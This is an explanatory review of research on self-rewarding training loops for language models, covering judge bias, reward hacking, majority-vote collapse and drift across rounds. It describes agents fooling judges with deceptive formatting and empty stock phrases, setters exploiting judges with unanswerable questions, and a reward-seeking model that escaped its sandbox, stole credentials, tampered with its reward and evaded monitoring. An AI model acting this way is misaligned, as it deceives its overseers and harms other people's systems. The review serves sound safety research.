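*CREAM* (2025) tries to identify unreliable preferences by comparing how the current model and the previous round's model rank the same answers. It trains less strongly on preferences when the rankings disagree. This should reduce the effect of random grading errors, but not of mistakes that both versions make. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2026) addresses the problem that a model's best and worst answers become more alike as it improves, so it learns less from comparing them. The method takes the rejected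 answers from the original model and uses a further-trained version to help choose the preferred ones, so that the two answers in each pair stay different.

In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had the model judge individual steps of mathematical reasoning instead of whole answers. A solution can fail because of one bad step, which a single overall grade doesn't identify. They report that the model improved at mathematics over successive rounds and remained a good judge of steps, although they added no new grading examples after the start.

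*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) theoretically analyzes a simpler reward that doesn't require the model to write a grade. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, so training raises the probability of answers that were already likely. On the divisibility problem from the first section, 62.5% of the answers were 53, which is wrong. If an update squared each answer's probability and rescaled the results to add up to 100%, the share of 53s would rise to 74%. This reward can make a model more reliable when its most likely answer is right, but it includes no independent check of whether that answer is right.

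### Self-preference

*Self-preference* is a model's tendency to rate its own answers above those of others. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found this tendency in GPT-4 and Llama 2 when the models judged summaries. When the researchers trained models to recognize their own writing better, self-preference also increased. However, Davidson and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which models preferred stronger models' answers to their own.

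A model may often prefer its own answers because they are better, so a high rate of self-preference does not by itself show bias. Separating bias from quality requires questions with known answers. Suppose a judge chooses between its own answer and another model's on 100 questions where exactly one of the two is right, and its own answer is right on 60. If it picks its own answer 70 times, at least 10 of those picks must be wrong, but the other 60 could all be correct.

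*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) measured self-preference on mathematics, factual questions and code. Much of the self-preference of stronger models was legitimate, because their answers were right more often. But harmful bias remained on questions the judge had answered wrongly, and this bias was more pronounced in stronger models, although they made fewer mistakes. Having the judge reason at length before deciding reduced the harmful bias.

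In a training loop, general self-preference may do less harm than these studies suggest, because all the answers in a GRPO group come from the same agent. If the judge adds one point to every answer, the group's average also rises by one point and the advantages stay the same. The extra point matters only if it pushes scores to the top of the scale. This happened in Wu and colleagues' experiment, and Song and colleagues found that 10 out of 10 was the most common self-assigned score for every model they examined.

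A greater danger is that the judge prefers some of the agent's answers to others for the wrong reason. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), Wataoka and colleagues found that model judges overrated text that they found easy to predict, whether or not they had written it. In a loop, a judge with this bias would favour the agent's most typical answers. If the agent usually makes a certain mistake, the judge could score that mistake above a rare correct answer.

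### J-Zero: pairs with a known order

A judge trained on its own scores, as the one in Agentic Self-Learning seems to be, can reinforce its own mistakes. A meta-judge doesn't prevent this, because it is the same model with a different prompt.

In J-Zero, Chu and colleagues train the judge on pairs of answers labelled according to how the models produced them. In a *role pair*, the agent and the setter answer the same task, and the judge learns to prefer the agent's answer because the setter's should be worse. In a *decomposition pair*, the setter splits a task into three to five parts, the agent answers each part, and the setter combines the results. The judge learns to prefer the combined answer to one that the agent wrote in a single attempt, because the combined answer should be better.

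The judge gives each answer a number, and its training minimizes

loss = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of other answer)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the difference into a probability. If the judge scores the preferred answer one point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores it one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training changes the scores more strongly.

The judge's previous scores don't affect these labels, but the labels can still be wrong. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model, compare the answers in each pair in both orders, and dropped ties. Its choice matched the label for 87.9% of the role pairs in the first round, but only about 66% later. They attribute the decline to harder tasks, on which both the setter and the agent write weak answers. Splitting up a task only helps once the agent can do the parts well, and agreement on decomposition pairs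 started at 21.1%, stayed below 50% through the third round, then rose to between 70 and 80%.

Chu and colleagues argue that role pairs provide a good signal early in training and decomposition pairs provide it later, but they train on equal numbers of both throughout. Averaging the two agreement rates suggests that only about 55% of the labels were right in the first round and about 70% later. Nothing inside the loop shows which kind of pair to trust, so a developer would need an outside judge to find out when decomposition starts to help.

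The judge might also learn to recognize how an answer was made instead of how good it is, since combined answers, for example, could have a distinctive structure. Results on RM-Bench, a separate test containing pairs of answers from outside the loop, give some reassurance. The judge's average accuracy rose from 92.61% to 93.95%, and its accuracy on the hardest pairs, in which the better answer has the plainer style, rose from 85.08% to 89.85%. If the judge had merely learned to score elaborate answers higher, its accuracy on these hardest pairs should have fallen.

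### How much training the judge adds

The main J-Zero experiment used a setter and agent with 4 billion weights. Over ten rounds, the average score rose from 44.91 to 54.38 on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.58 to 20.81 on open-ended tasks. With a frozen judge, scores were similar for the first three rounds and then levelled off, ending 1.66 points lower on checkable tasks and 4.44 points lower on open-ended ones. Removing the decomposition pairs lowered scores more than removing the role pairs did.

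However, the version with a frozen judge still got about 82% of the gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. Both versions started with Skywork, a judge that other people had already trained, so much of the improvement came from an agent learning to satisfy that judge. Chu and colleagues leave for future work the use of a judge built from the same starting model as the agent.

They also tried a smaller judge from the same Skywork series:

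| Judge | Checkable tasks: frozen | Checkable tasks: trained | Open-ended tasks: frozen | Open-ended tasks: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 52.72 | 54.38 | 16.37 | 20.81 |
| 3 billion weights | 52.06 | 52.62 | 19.58 | 22.33 |

Training the judge helped in every comparison, which makes the finding more convincing. But the smaller frozen judge did 3.21 points better on open-ended tasks than the larger one, a difference about as large as the gain from training either judge. The choice of judge, or chance variation between runs, may therefore matter as much as training the judge.

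The results also call for caution because Chu and colleagues used benchmark scores to decide when to stop training and which version to report. This tends to inflate every method's scores. The gains were also much smaller with a Llama model, whose average rose from 44.13 to 46.02 on checkable tasks and from 16.97 to 17.32 on open-ended ones.

### Frozen judges and no judges

*Language Self-Play for Data-Free Training* (2025), by Kuba, Gu and colleagues, takes a simpler approach and keeps an outside reward model fixed. One language model writes instructions as the setter and follows them as the agent. The setter earns a reward when the answers score badly, and the agent earns one when they score well. The language model also rates the quality of each exchange, and the program adds this rating to both rewards to encourage sensible instructions. The fixed judge can't pick up new biases during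 training, but it will keep missing any errors it already misses. Once it gives all the agent's answers similarly high scores, the agent has little left to learn.

*G-Zero* (2026), from the lead author of R-Zero, uses no judge. According to Chu and colleagues, the setter writes hints, the program uses them to construct pairs of the agent's answers, and DPO trains the agent on these pairs. The agent therefore has no judge to exploit, but the quality of its training depends on the hints.

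Chu and colleagues ran G-Zero on the same 4-billion-weight model they used for J-Zero. G-Zero peaked in the second round, with averages of 47.41 on checkable tasks and 10.89 on open-ended ones, well below J-Zero's. This comparison doesn't show that a judge is necessary, because only J-Zero had the advantage of a ready-made reward model.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and Kimi K2

AI companies have used self-grading in much larger models, with outside information to keep the judge accurate. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (DeepSeek, 2025) describes a model that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. DeepSeek began with about 17,500 contest problems and had experts score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. It then trained a judge to find faults in a proof and predict the experts' score.

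A judge could predict the right score while citing faults that don't exist, so the developers also trained a meta-judge to check whether the faults are real, using expert assessments of the judge's criticisms. When the developers used its verdicts in the judge's reward, the average quality of the criticisms, as rated by the meta-judge, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores were no less accurate.

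The developers found clear evidence of self-preference. When they asked the proof writer to assess its own work, it tended to claim that a proof was correct even when the separate judge could easily find errors. They therefore made honest self-assessment part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score depends on how closely the writer's grade matches the judge's and on whether the faults the writer describes are real. If the judge gives a proof 0, the writer can earn 0.24 by also giving it 0 and explaining the error correctly, but earns nothing by giving it full marks. A writer that can't fix an error therefore scores higher by reporting it.

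As the proofs became harder to grade, the system produced new training labels by running the judge many times and using the meta-judge to confirm the faults the judge reported. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely. The final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, using a lot of computing time to write, check and revise its proofs. This is much stronger evidence for self-grading than a small gain on AlpacaEval, but the judge's standards came from expert scores in the earlier rounds.

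Moonshot AI used a broader form of self-grading for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a judge that compares pairs of the model's answers to open-ended requests, using written criteria. Some criteria apply to all answers, some target known ways of gaming the reward, and some come from people working on particular kinds of request. The developers trained the judge on existing preference data before reinforcement learning began.

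During training, Moonshot's developers kept updating the judge with the model's attempts at tasks that a program could check. They hoped that learning to recognize a correct solution to a coding problem would also make the judge more reliable on tasks such as essays. It may not, because a judge can get better at finding errors in code without learning anything about tone or style. The developers also warn that their criteria may favour confident, assertive answers even when a question is ambiguous. Practice on coding problems with definite answers seems unlikely to correct that.

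## Reward hacking inside the loop

*Reward hacking* is raising the score without doing better at what the score was meant to measure. For example, if a judge gives confident answers higher scores, an agent can raise its score by sounding confident. The agent doesn't need to intend this. If an attempt happens to score well, training makes similar attempts more common.

Reward hacking has more ways to arise in a three-role loop than in ordinary training, because the model writes the questions as well as the answers. The setter can find questions that the judge grades inaccurately, and the agent can find answers that the judge grades too generously. If the agent and the judge come to share a mistake, repeating it earns the same reward as a correct answer. Even a perfect checker doesn't stop every trick by the setter, such as the long "or" theorems in Self-Guided Self-Play.

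### The setter exploits the judge

Sun and colleagues ran Agentic Self-Learning without the phase that trains the judge. At first the setter wrote harder questions and the agent caught up. By the third cycle the setter was writing questions that were far too hard or had no answer, and the agent's test accuracy stopped rising. According to Sun and colleagues, these questions were so far beyond the judge's ability that its scores were close to random.

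The setter's reward is the entropy of the agent's eight scores, so it gets a high reward when the scores are random. If the judge accepts each answer to a nonsense question with a probability of one half, the entropy is near its maximum of 1 bit. For a sound question that the agent solves 90% of the time, it is near 0.47 bits. Because eight scores are a small sample, the average rewards would be lower, about 0.90 and 0.37 bits, but the reward for the nonsense question is still more than twice as large.

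A sound question that the agent solves half the time would receive the same reward as the nonsense. But such questions are hard to write, and their reward falls once the agent learns to solve them, whereas an unsolvable question is rewarded for as long as the judge keeps guessing. If the judge marked every answer wrong, *p* and the reward would both be zero, so the formula discourages unanswerable questions only when the judge can identify them.

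The filter on new questions gives little protection because it relies on the same judge. Suppose the judge grades the setter's own answer eight times, and the question passes if the average exceeds 0.5. If the judge grades nonsense questions at random, 36% of them get through.

Sun and colleagues call the judge "frozen" in their abstract, but when describing the experiment they say only that it was not explicitly trained. All three roles share weights, so training the setter and the agent probably changed the judge too. Its scores may have become random because the questions became too hard for it, because training for the other roles damaged it, or both. Sun and colleagues infer the randomness from reward and accuracy curves, without counting the unsolvable questions.

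Restoring the judge's training greatly reduced the problem, and the agent kept improving for longer. This is a little surprising, because the judge seems to have been learning to match its own earlier scores. But greater consistency could weaken this exploit even if the judge became no more accurate. If the judge always rejects or always accepts the answers to a strange question, the setter earns no entropy reward for asking it. The judge probably gained more than consistency, since its accuracy on outside test pairs also rose.

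Progress still levelled off after several rounds. In the third round, Sun and colleagues gave the judge real verification data equal to 1% of Search-R1's training set. Like the judge's test pairs, this data combined known answers to human-written questions with wrong answers from GPT-4o-mini. The agent then reached higher test accuracy than in the run where the judge trained only on self-generated data. They conclude that the judge's ability limits how far the whole loop can improve.

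That is plausible, but the evidence is one comparison on a chart. The paper doesn't describe a control run with the same amount of extra self-generated data. The roles also share weights, so the agent may have benefited directly from the judge's practice on human-written questions.

### The agent exploits the judge

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B while a fixed copy of the same model judged its answers without an answer key. The judge saw only the text inside the answer tags, so commentary outside them couldn't sway it.

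Their first task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the agent combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, for example, (7 × 3) − 2 is a solution. A short program can check this, and the researchers used one to monitor the judge. They tried four judging prompts, ranging from simple to very explicit about what to check.

Early in training, the judge rejected nearly all wrong solutions with all four prompts. Later, the share it rejected fell substantially with three of them, and the agent's reward diverged from its true success rate. The researchers describe agents that used deceptive formatting and misleading calculations to win approval. Only the most explicit prompt remained effective throughout training, and with it the agent gained about 20% over the baseline, the same as an agent trained with the checking program.

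A model with 7 billion weights can therefore grade itself reliably on at least one task. However, the researchers had repeatedly rewritten the prompt to reduce false positives, which can't be counted without a checker. On a task without one, all four prompts would have looked equally good at the start, and the three bad ones might later have looked better because a judge that accepts wrong answers gives higher rewards.

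The judge was less accurate on simple integration problems, where it passed about 10% of wrong answers and failed about 10% of right ones, but the agent still improved. The share of wrong answers that passed rose gradually during training, as one would expect if the remaining mistakes were increasingly ones the judge couldn't detect. Some of these apparent false positives were right answers in a format the checking program couldn't parse.

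Simonds and colleagues then closed the loop by having the model also write its own integration problems. Its score on the qualifying exam for the 2025 MIT Integration Bee rose to 43%, which they report as an 8% improvement, and then levelled off. They suspect the fixed judge caused the plateau. They note that the model beat GPT-4o, which scored 42%, but the exam has only 20 questions, so a one-point lead means very little. The 9,000 practice problems were apparently variants of the exam's own questions, which makes the exam an outside input to the training and a rather favorable test of the model.

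An agent can sometimes earn reward without attempting the task. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the agent's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The agent was writing stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, marked them correct even though its prompt contained the reference answer.

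They went on to test ten empty responses, including single punctuation marks and a blank space, on five sets of questions. Every acceptance was an error:

| Judge | Average share accepted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
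| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with empty responses in its training data | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These models are all old, and newer ones may do better. But an ordinary test of judging would not have revealed the weakness. On normal answers, the larger Qwen model's agreement with human markers was 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance agreement, and the last judge in the table scored 0.90. A judge can be nearly as good as another on answers that people collect but far worse on those that an agent learns to produce.

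GRPO quickly reinforces responses that exploit a weakness in the judge, because a lone success in a group gets the largest advantage. If an agent makes seven real attempts at a hard question, all wrong, and gives one empty response that the judge accepts, training pushes it strongly towards the empty response. The agent therefore learns the trick fastest on questions it can't solve, which are the questions many setters get the most reward for writing.

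Simonds and colleagues suggest that more capable judges may be harder to fool. In their experiment, GPT-4o resisted exploitation while grading a stronger 7-billion-weight agent, whose exam score rose from 50% to 67%, well above GPT-4o's own 42%. But they stopped the run because of cost while the agent was still improving, so the agent might have found a weakness in a longer run. GPT-4o also accepted more than half of one kind of empty response on school mathematics. Larger judges are not necessarily harder to fool either. Among the Qwen2.5 judges, those with 32 and 72 billion weights were easier to fool than those with 7 and 14 billion, which did best overall.

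### The agent and the judge agree on a mistake

When a majority vote supplies the labels, as in R-Zero, nobody has to fool anybody, because the agent's own answers act as the judge.

In the divisibility problem from the first section, five of the eight answers were 53 and only three were the correct answer, 47, so the vote makes 53 the label. Suppose each update doubles the odds of the winning answer. The table shows the results for this problem and for another where the winning answer also got five of eight votes but is correct. The last column gives the average for 100 problems, 70 where the correct answer leads and 30 where a wrong one does.

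| Updates | Training reward, both problems | Accuracy, leading answer right | Accuracy, leading answer wrong | Accuracy over 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 23.1% | 60.8% |
| 2 | 87.0% | 87.0% | 13.0% | 64.8% |
| 3 | 93.0% | 93.0% | 7.0% | 67.2% |
| 4 | 96.4% | 96.4% | 3.6% | 68.6% |

The reward rises identically for both problems, so it can't show which one is going wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) shows more generally that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. Early in training, chance can decide a close vote. In a new group of eight answers to the divisibility problem, the answer 47 would win outright about 14% of the time.

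The last column shows why accuracy can rise at first even though some problems get worse. It also shows that average accuracy can't pass 70%, the share of problems on which the original vote was right, unless learning on one problem helps with others.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, observed both a rise in accuracy and a problem worse than a limit on that rise. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems written by people, but instead of using the answers, they took a vote among 32 attempts at each problem. On two of their three training sets, the model did about as well on separate competition problems as a model trained with the true answers. At its best, its accuracy was roughly double the starting model's.

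On the third set, DAPO, which has 17,398 harder problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed. After 1,200 updates the model answered every problem with 1, surrounded by meaningless text. A model trained with the true answers kept improving. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO, and the smaller model collapsed on one of the easier sets when trained for more than two passes through the data.

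The reward depends only on agreement, and answering 1 to every problem guarantees agreement without any mathematics. This collapse to a single answer can't be predicted from the table above, since a model that became unanimous on each problem separately would still give different answers to different problems, many of them right. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on harder problems, abandoning existing knowledge is easier for the model than learning to solve them.

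Another of their experiments supports the distinction. When they trained the model on only the 30 problems from one competition, its attempts at nearly every problem converged on one answer, but its accuracy stayed high. Once all the attempts at a problem agree, their advantages are zero, so training stops before the model learns the shortcut. A setter removes this stopping point by supplying many new problems.

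During the collapse on DAPO, the training reward suddenly rose, as did the KL divergence from the starting model, which measures how far the model's output has moved. A jump in divergence is a useful warning that needs no answer key, but it doesn't show whether the model has improved. Counting how many different problems get the same answer would catch a model that always answers 1, but it would miss one that wrongly answers 53 every time it attempts a particular problem. Detecting that requires measuring accuracy on problems kept out of training, using answers from outside the loop.

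### Whether cheating spreads to other behaviour

The damage from a collapse may be mostly limited to the subject the model trained on. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compared models before and after self-rewarded training collapsed on mathematics. Where the reward was a majority vote, scores on coding tests and on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, were similar before and after. The model had learned to put a consistent wrong answer in the answer box, but its reasoning remained largely orderly. Where the reward was the model's own certainty, scores on the other tests fell too. Shafayat and colleagues found meaningless text after 1,200 updates, which suggests that majority voting can also do wider damage if training goes on long enough.

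More worryingly, a model that learns to cheat in training may also learn to behave badly elsewhere. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported such a link in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested it at a larger scale in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 of the company's production environments that they knew it could cheat in.

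In simulated cybersecurity tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. The version from before this training never made an unauthorized attack. The trained model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader to satisfy, and the researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. A willingness to do almost anything for a high score seems to have carried over from training, which is narrower than general malice but would still be dangerous in a model that acts on real systems.

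Here, unlike in a three-role loop, developers had built the tasks and the graders, the model couldn't rewrite either, and the researchers had chosen environments with known weaknesses. The model was also far larger than those typical of loop experiments, which have 3 to 8 billion weights, and could carry out long sequences of actions. An agent that has learned to answer 1 to everything, or to write an empty phrase, doesn't have the abilities needed to attack anyone.

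A loop could come closer to Anthropic's experiment if it used a capable model with tools and an exploitable judge. It might even be worse, because a setter could keep producing tasks that reward cheating. This is speculation, and the experiments on three-role loops described so far measured benchmark scores, which wouldn't detect this kind of behaviour. Ordinary safety tests might also miss it. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic says that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

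### Remedies and what they cost

*Training the judge alongside the other roles* has some support. It delayed the setter's exploit in Agentic Self-Learning, and in J-Zero it did a few points better than keeping the judge frozen. But it takes extra computation in every round, and it can make things worse if the judge's own reward can be exploited, as with the meta-judge that learned to prefer generous grades. A judge trained only on signals from inside the loop also cannot detect a mistake that it shares with the agent.

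*Teaching the judge about known tricks* takes little work. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, cut each down to its first sentence, labelled it wrong, and added the results to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. The last two rows of the table of judges show that most of the protection came from the ordinary examples, but the additions cut the worst case from 11.5% to 2.9%. Agreement with human markers hardly changed, at 0.90 with the additions and 0.91 without them. The test used different strings but the same general kind of empty response as the additions, and an agent in training would go on searching for other kinds.

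Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt also helped a great deal in mathematics. For the larger Qwen judge, acceptance of empty responses on school problems fell from 87.6% to zero. But this works only if the judge has a reference answer to compare with, and the judge in Agentic Self-Learning doesn't have one.

*Early stopping* worked well for Shafayat and colleagues. They held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same point. A set this size can catch a collapse, but probably not a decline of one or two percentage points. Early stopping preserves the gains already made but doesn't add to them. On DAPO, the best result was about 75% of what training with true answers eventually reached.

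*Fixed offline labels* come from a single vote by the starting model before training. The agent can't change these labels by changing its answers, so it can no longer get a high reward by always answering 1. Training was much more stable, and results were comparable to those of the moving vote. However, wrong labels are never corrected, so the agent would still learn that the answer to the divisibility problem is 53. A setter also writes new questions every round, so the starting model has to keep labeling them, even as it falls further behind the agent. As a compromise, R-Zero fixes the labels within a round and holds a new vote in the next.

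Easier questions helped too. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the third of DAPO where the starting model's answers agreed most, it didn't collapse in three passes and did about as well as one trained on the full set with true answers. R-Zero's reward and filter take the opposite approach, favouring questions on which the agent's answers are split. The easy questions may only have postponed the collapse, because agreement quickly settled at around 90%, which left the model little to gain by cheating or to learn.

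The evidence for *ensembles*, in which several judges vote, is weak. Zhao and colleagues had single judges reason step by step and vote five times. Average acceptance of empty responses fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for the larger Qwen judge but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the smaller one. The experiment changed the prompt and the number of votes together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of voting. Voting can also make errors more frequent. If a judge accepts a certain trick 70% of the time, a majority of five independent votes accepts it 84% of the time.

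Different models often fall for the same tricks, which limits the benefit of using several as graders. On one set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o accepted a phrase that only promises a step-by-step solution 42.6% of the time, Claude 4 Sonnet 44.5% and the larger Qwen model 86.1%. Even if their errors were independent, a majority of the three would accept it about 61% of the time, which is worse than using GPT-4o alone. Requiring all three to agree would lower this to 16%, but it would take three times as much grading and reject more right answers. Training would also push the agent towards any trick that works on all three.

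*Small human-checked sets* offer the most benefit for the effort, because they add information that the loop can't produce. Sun and colleagues used theirs to train the judge, and Shafayat and colleagues used theirs to decide when to stop. The same set can't safely do both, since a judge may do well on the examples it was trained on and badly on everything else. The examples also have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, and GPT-4o-mini's wrong answers may not. Because a setter keeps changing what the agent practises on, a set that people checked before the first round may have little bearing on the questions in the tenth.

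## Drift over many rounds

*Drift* is gradual change that no one chose in tasks, standards, abilities or behaviour over many rounds. It can happen without any role exploiting its score. Suppose a setter starts with equal numbers of algebra and geometry questions, all of them sound, and the algebra questions earn an average reward of 0.9 and the geometry questions 0.8. If each round multiplies each topic's share by its average reward and then rescales the shares to total 100%, algebra makes up 91% of the questions after 20 rounds. The agent then gets little practice at geometry, but this isn't reward hacking, because each algebra question deserves its reward. In a real loop the agent would also get better at algebra, which would lower the reward for algebra questions and slow the shift.

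### Model collapse

Variety can shrink even without a reward. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained each new model on the output of the previous one. Rare kinds of data disappeared first, and after enough repetitions the output barely resembled the original data. They call this *model collapse*.

A bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, shows how drift happens. Each round draws 100 numbers from the current curve and uses their mean and variance to define the next one. The numbers lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the curve's true mean, so their variance is on average 99% of the curve's. After 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original. A typical run ends lower, at about 13%, because a few runs in which the variance happened to grow raise the average. The centre of the curve also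 moves, with a root-mean-square shift of 0.8 original standard deviations.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) reply in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers can keep the old data. Suppose the program keeps every number it has drawn, including the 100 from the original curve, and fits each new curve to the whole collection. Round *k* then multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(100k²). The expected variance falls by 1% in the first round but by 0.01% in the tenth, so 98.4% of it remains after 100 rounds, and hardly less after a million. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also prove that, for linear regression, the test error never exceeds about 1.64 times its first-round value if data accumulate, but keeps growing if each round replaces the data.

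*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach et al., 2024) analyses models that train on their own outputs when a reward influences which ones are kept. It proves that the average reward rises towards its maximum. This is what a developer wants if the reward covers everything that matters, but the model also gradually loses whatever scores slightly lower, like the geometry questions above. Mixing in real data at every round helps keep the model stable.

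These results apply only partly to a three-role loop. The bell-curve program refits its model from scratch, whereas a loop adjusts existing weights and often penalizes movement away from a reference copy, which should slow losses due to chance. R-Zero replaces its data each round, writing new questions and training only on those. Multi-Agent Evolve accumulates questions in a pool, but the model wrote nearly all of them, and the guarantee for accumulated data depends on keeping data from the original source. The filtering result assumes a fixed reward, which a Python interpreter or a frozen judge provides, but a co-trained judge may reward different things in each round. The theory therefore gives reasons to expect narrowing but doesn't predict how fast it will happen.

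### Different questions, same skill

R-Zero's repetition penalty compares only wording, so it doesn't detect when two puzzles share few words but require the same mathematics. For example, one puzzle gives the total numbers of heads and legs on a farm and asks how many of the animals are rabbits, while another gives the total numbers of vehicles and wheels in a car park and asks how many of the vehicles are motorcycles. The agent solves both with the same pair of equations.

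Li and colleagues designed R-Diverse to catch it. A separate model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, writes a Python function that solves each question, with the numbers pulled out and words such as "rabbits" replaced by letters. An encoder turns the function into a list of numbers, and the program compares questions by the angle between their lists. It remembers the questions that passed the difficulty filter in earlier rounds, and subtracts a penalty from the setter's reward for resembling them:

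penalty = ½ max(0, highest similarity − 0.5) + ½ max(0, average similarity − 0.25)

The highest similarity detects a near-copy of one old question, and the average detects a question in an area the setter has already covered heavily. If the closest match has a similarity of 0.9 and the average is 0.45, the penalty is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. R-Diverse caps the reward for difficulty at 0.5, so this penalty removes more than half of that maximum. The agent also takes 30% of its training questions from earlier rounds, which is a form of accumulation.

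R-Diverse raised a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model's average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.58 to 52.59 over five rounds. With the same model, R-Zero reached 49.1 in the third round but fell to 42.9 by the fifth, almost to its starting score. With 8 billion weights, R-Diverse reached 56.46, while R-Zero fell from 54.69 after three rounds to 53.1 after five.

The steady rise is less certain than it looks. On the 2025 AIME, a short mathematics competition, the smaller model's scores in successive rounds were 11.67, 2.19, 6.25, 16.04 and 11.04. Without that test, its average rises from 55.2 to 58.1, stays there in the third round, dips to 57.6 and ends at 59.5. That is still very different from R-Zero's decline. Removing the memory penalty and the old questions together lowered the score by 2.97 points, and removing the skill measure lowered it by 2.09, but both versions finished far above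 R-Zero.

To check whether the questions had become more varied, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each new question with the three most similar questions from earlier rounds. The share that GPT-4o called duplicates rose from 71% to 84% in R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% in R-Diverse. The percentages themselves mean little, because GPT-4o had instructions to choose "duplicate" when in doubt and to count any two problems that use the same core method as duplicates. The trends are more informative, but the test somewhat favours R-Diverse, because the program picks the three earlier questions by code similarity, which R-Diverse trains its setter to reduce. If the setter learned to repeat questions in ways the encoder missed, GPT-4o would not see the closest matches either.

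R-Diverse relies on more outside components than R-Zero, since the coding model and the encoder both come from outside the loop. Li and colleagues warn that their measure may not work in subjects that are hard to turn into code.

### Early stagnation

The range of R-Zero's questions can narrow well before its scores fall. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all the narrowing happened between the first and second rounds. One of their measures is the *Vendi score*, the effective number of different kinds of item in a collection. If 100 questions formed four equal groups, identical within each group and unrelated between groups, the score would be 4. R-Zero's Vendi score settled early, but two common measures, the overlap in wording and the share of questions clearly unlike any earlier one, stayed flat throughout.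 A developer who watched only those two would have missed the change.

The questions also seem to have become too easy. Dineen and colleagues report that "mean difficulty" rose from 0.50 to 0.86 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Higher values apparently mean easier questions, because they compare this measure with the filter's upper limit of 0.7 on the agent's success rate. By the fifth round, only 6.4% of the larger model's questions fell within the filter's range.

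One remedy, vocabulary dropout, bans a random 15% or 25% of the setter's tokens before each batch, except those it needs for formatting. If "integer" is banned, the setter has to find another wording or ask about something else. The banned tokens change with every batch, which makes it harder for the setter to settle on one template.

| Model | Untrained | R-Zero, five rounds | 15% banned | 25% banned |
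|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 30.1 | 38.3 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 38.9 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 43.8 |

The best result is a gain of 4.4 points over R-Zero with the larger model. About 70% of that gain comes from two competition tests, AMC and the 2025 AIME, and R-Zero's AMC score has a standard error of 7.7 points. With the smaller model, the light ban gained only a point and the heavier one made results worse.

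A separate experiment gives better evidence that the questions improved. Dineen and colleagues took the final questions from the larger model's dropout and R-Zero runs, kept those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, and trained a fresh 4-billion-weight model on each set. The model averaged 41.3 with the dropout questions and 38.2 with R-Zero's. GPT-5-mini had checked both sets, so the difference is unlikely to come from the dropout set having fewer wrong answers.

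Greater variety did not stop the answers from getting worse. Dineen and colleagues trained the agent on the setter's stated answers instead of R-Zero's majority vote. With and without dropout, the share of stated answers that were correct fell from 56–81% in the first round to about 32–39% in the last. Banning words doesn't help the program distinguish hard questions from badly posed ones.

After five rounds, their smaller R-Zero model still scored 8 points higher than at the start, whereas Li and colleagues' smaller model had lost nearly all its gain. The two groups used different training labels and test settings, so the size of R-Zero's decline evidently depends on the setup.

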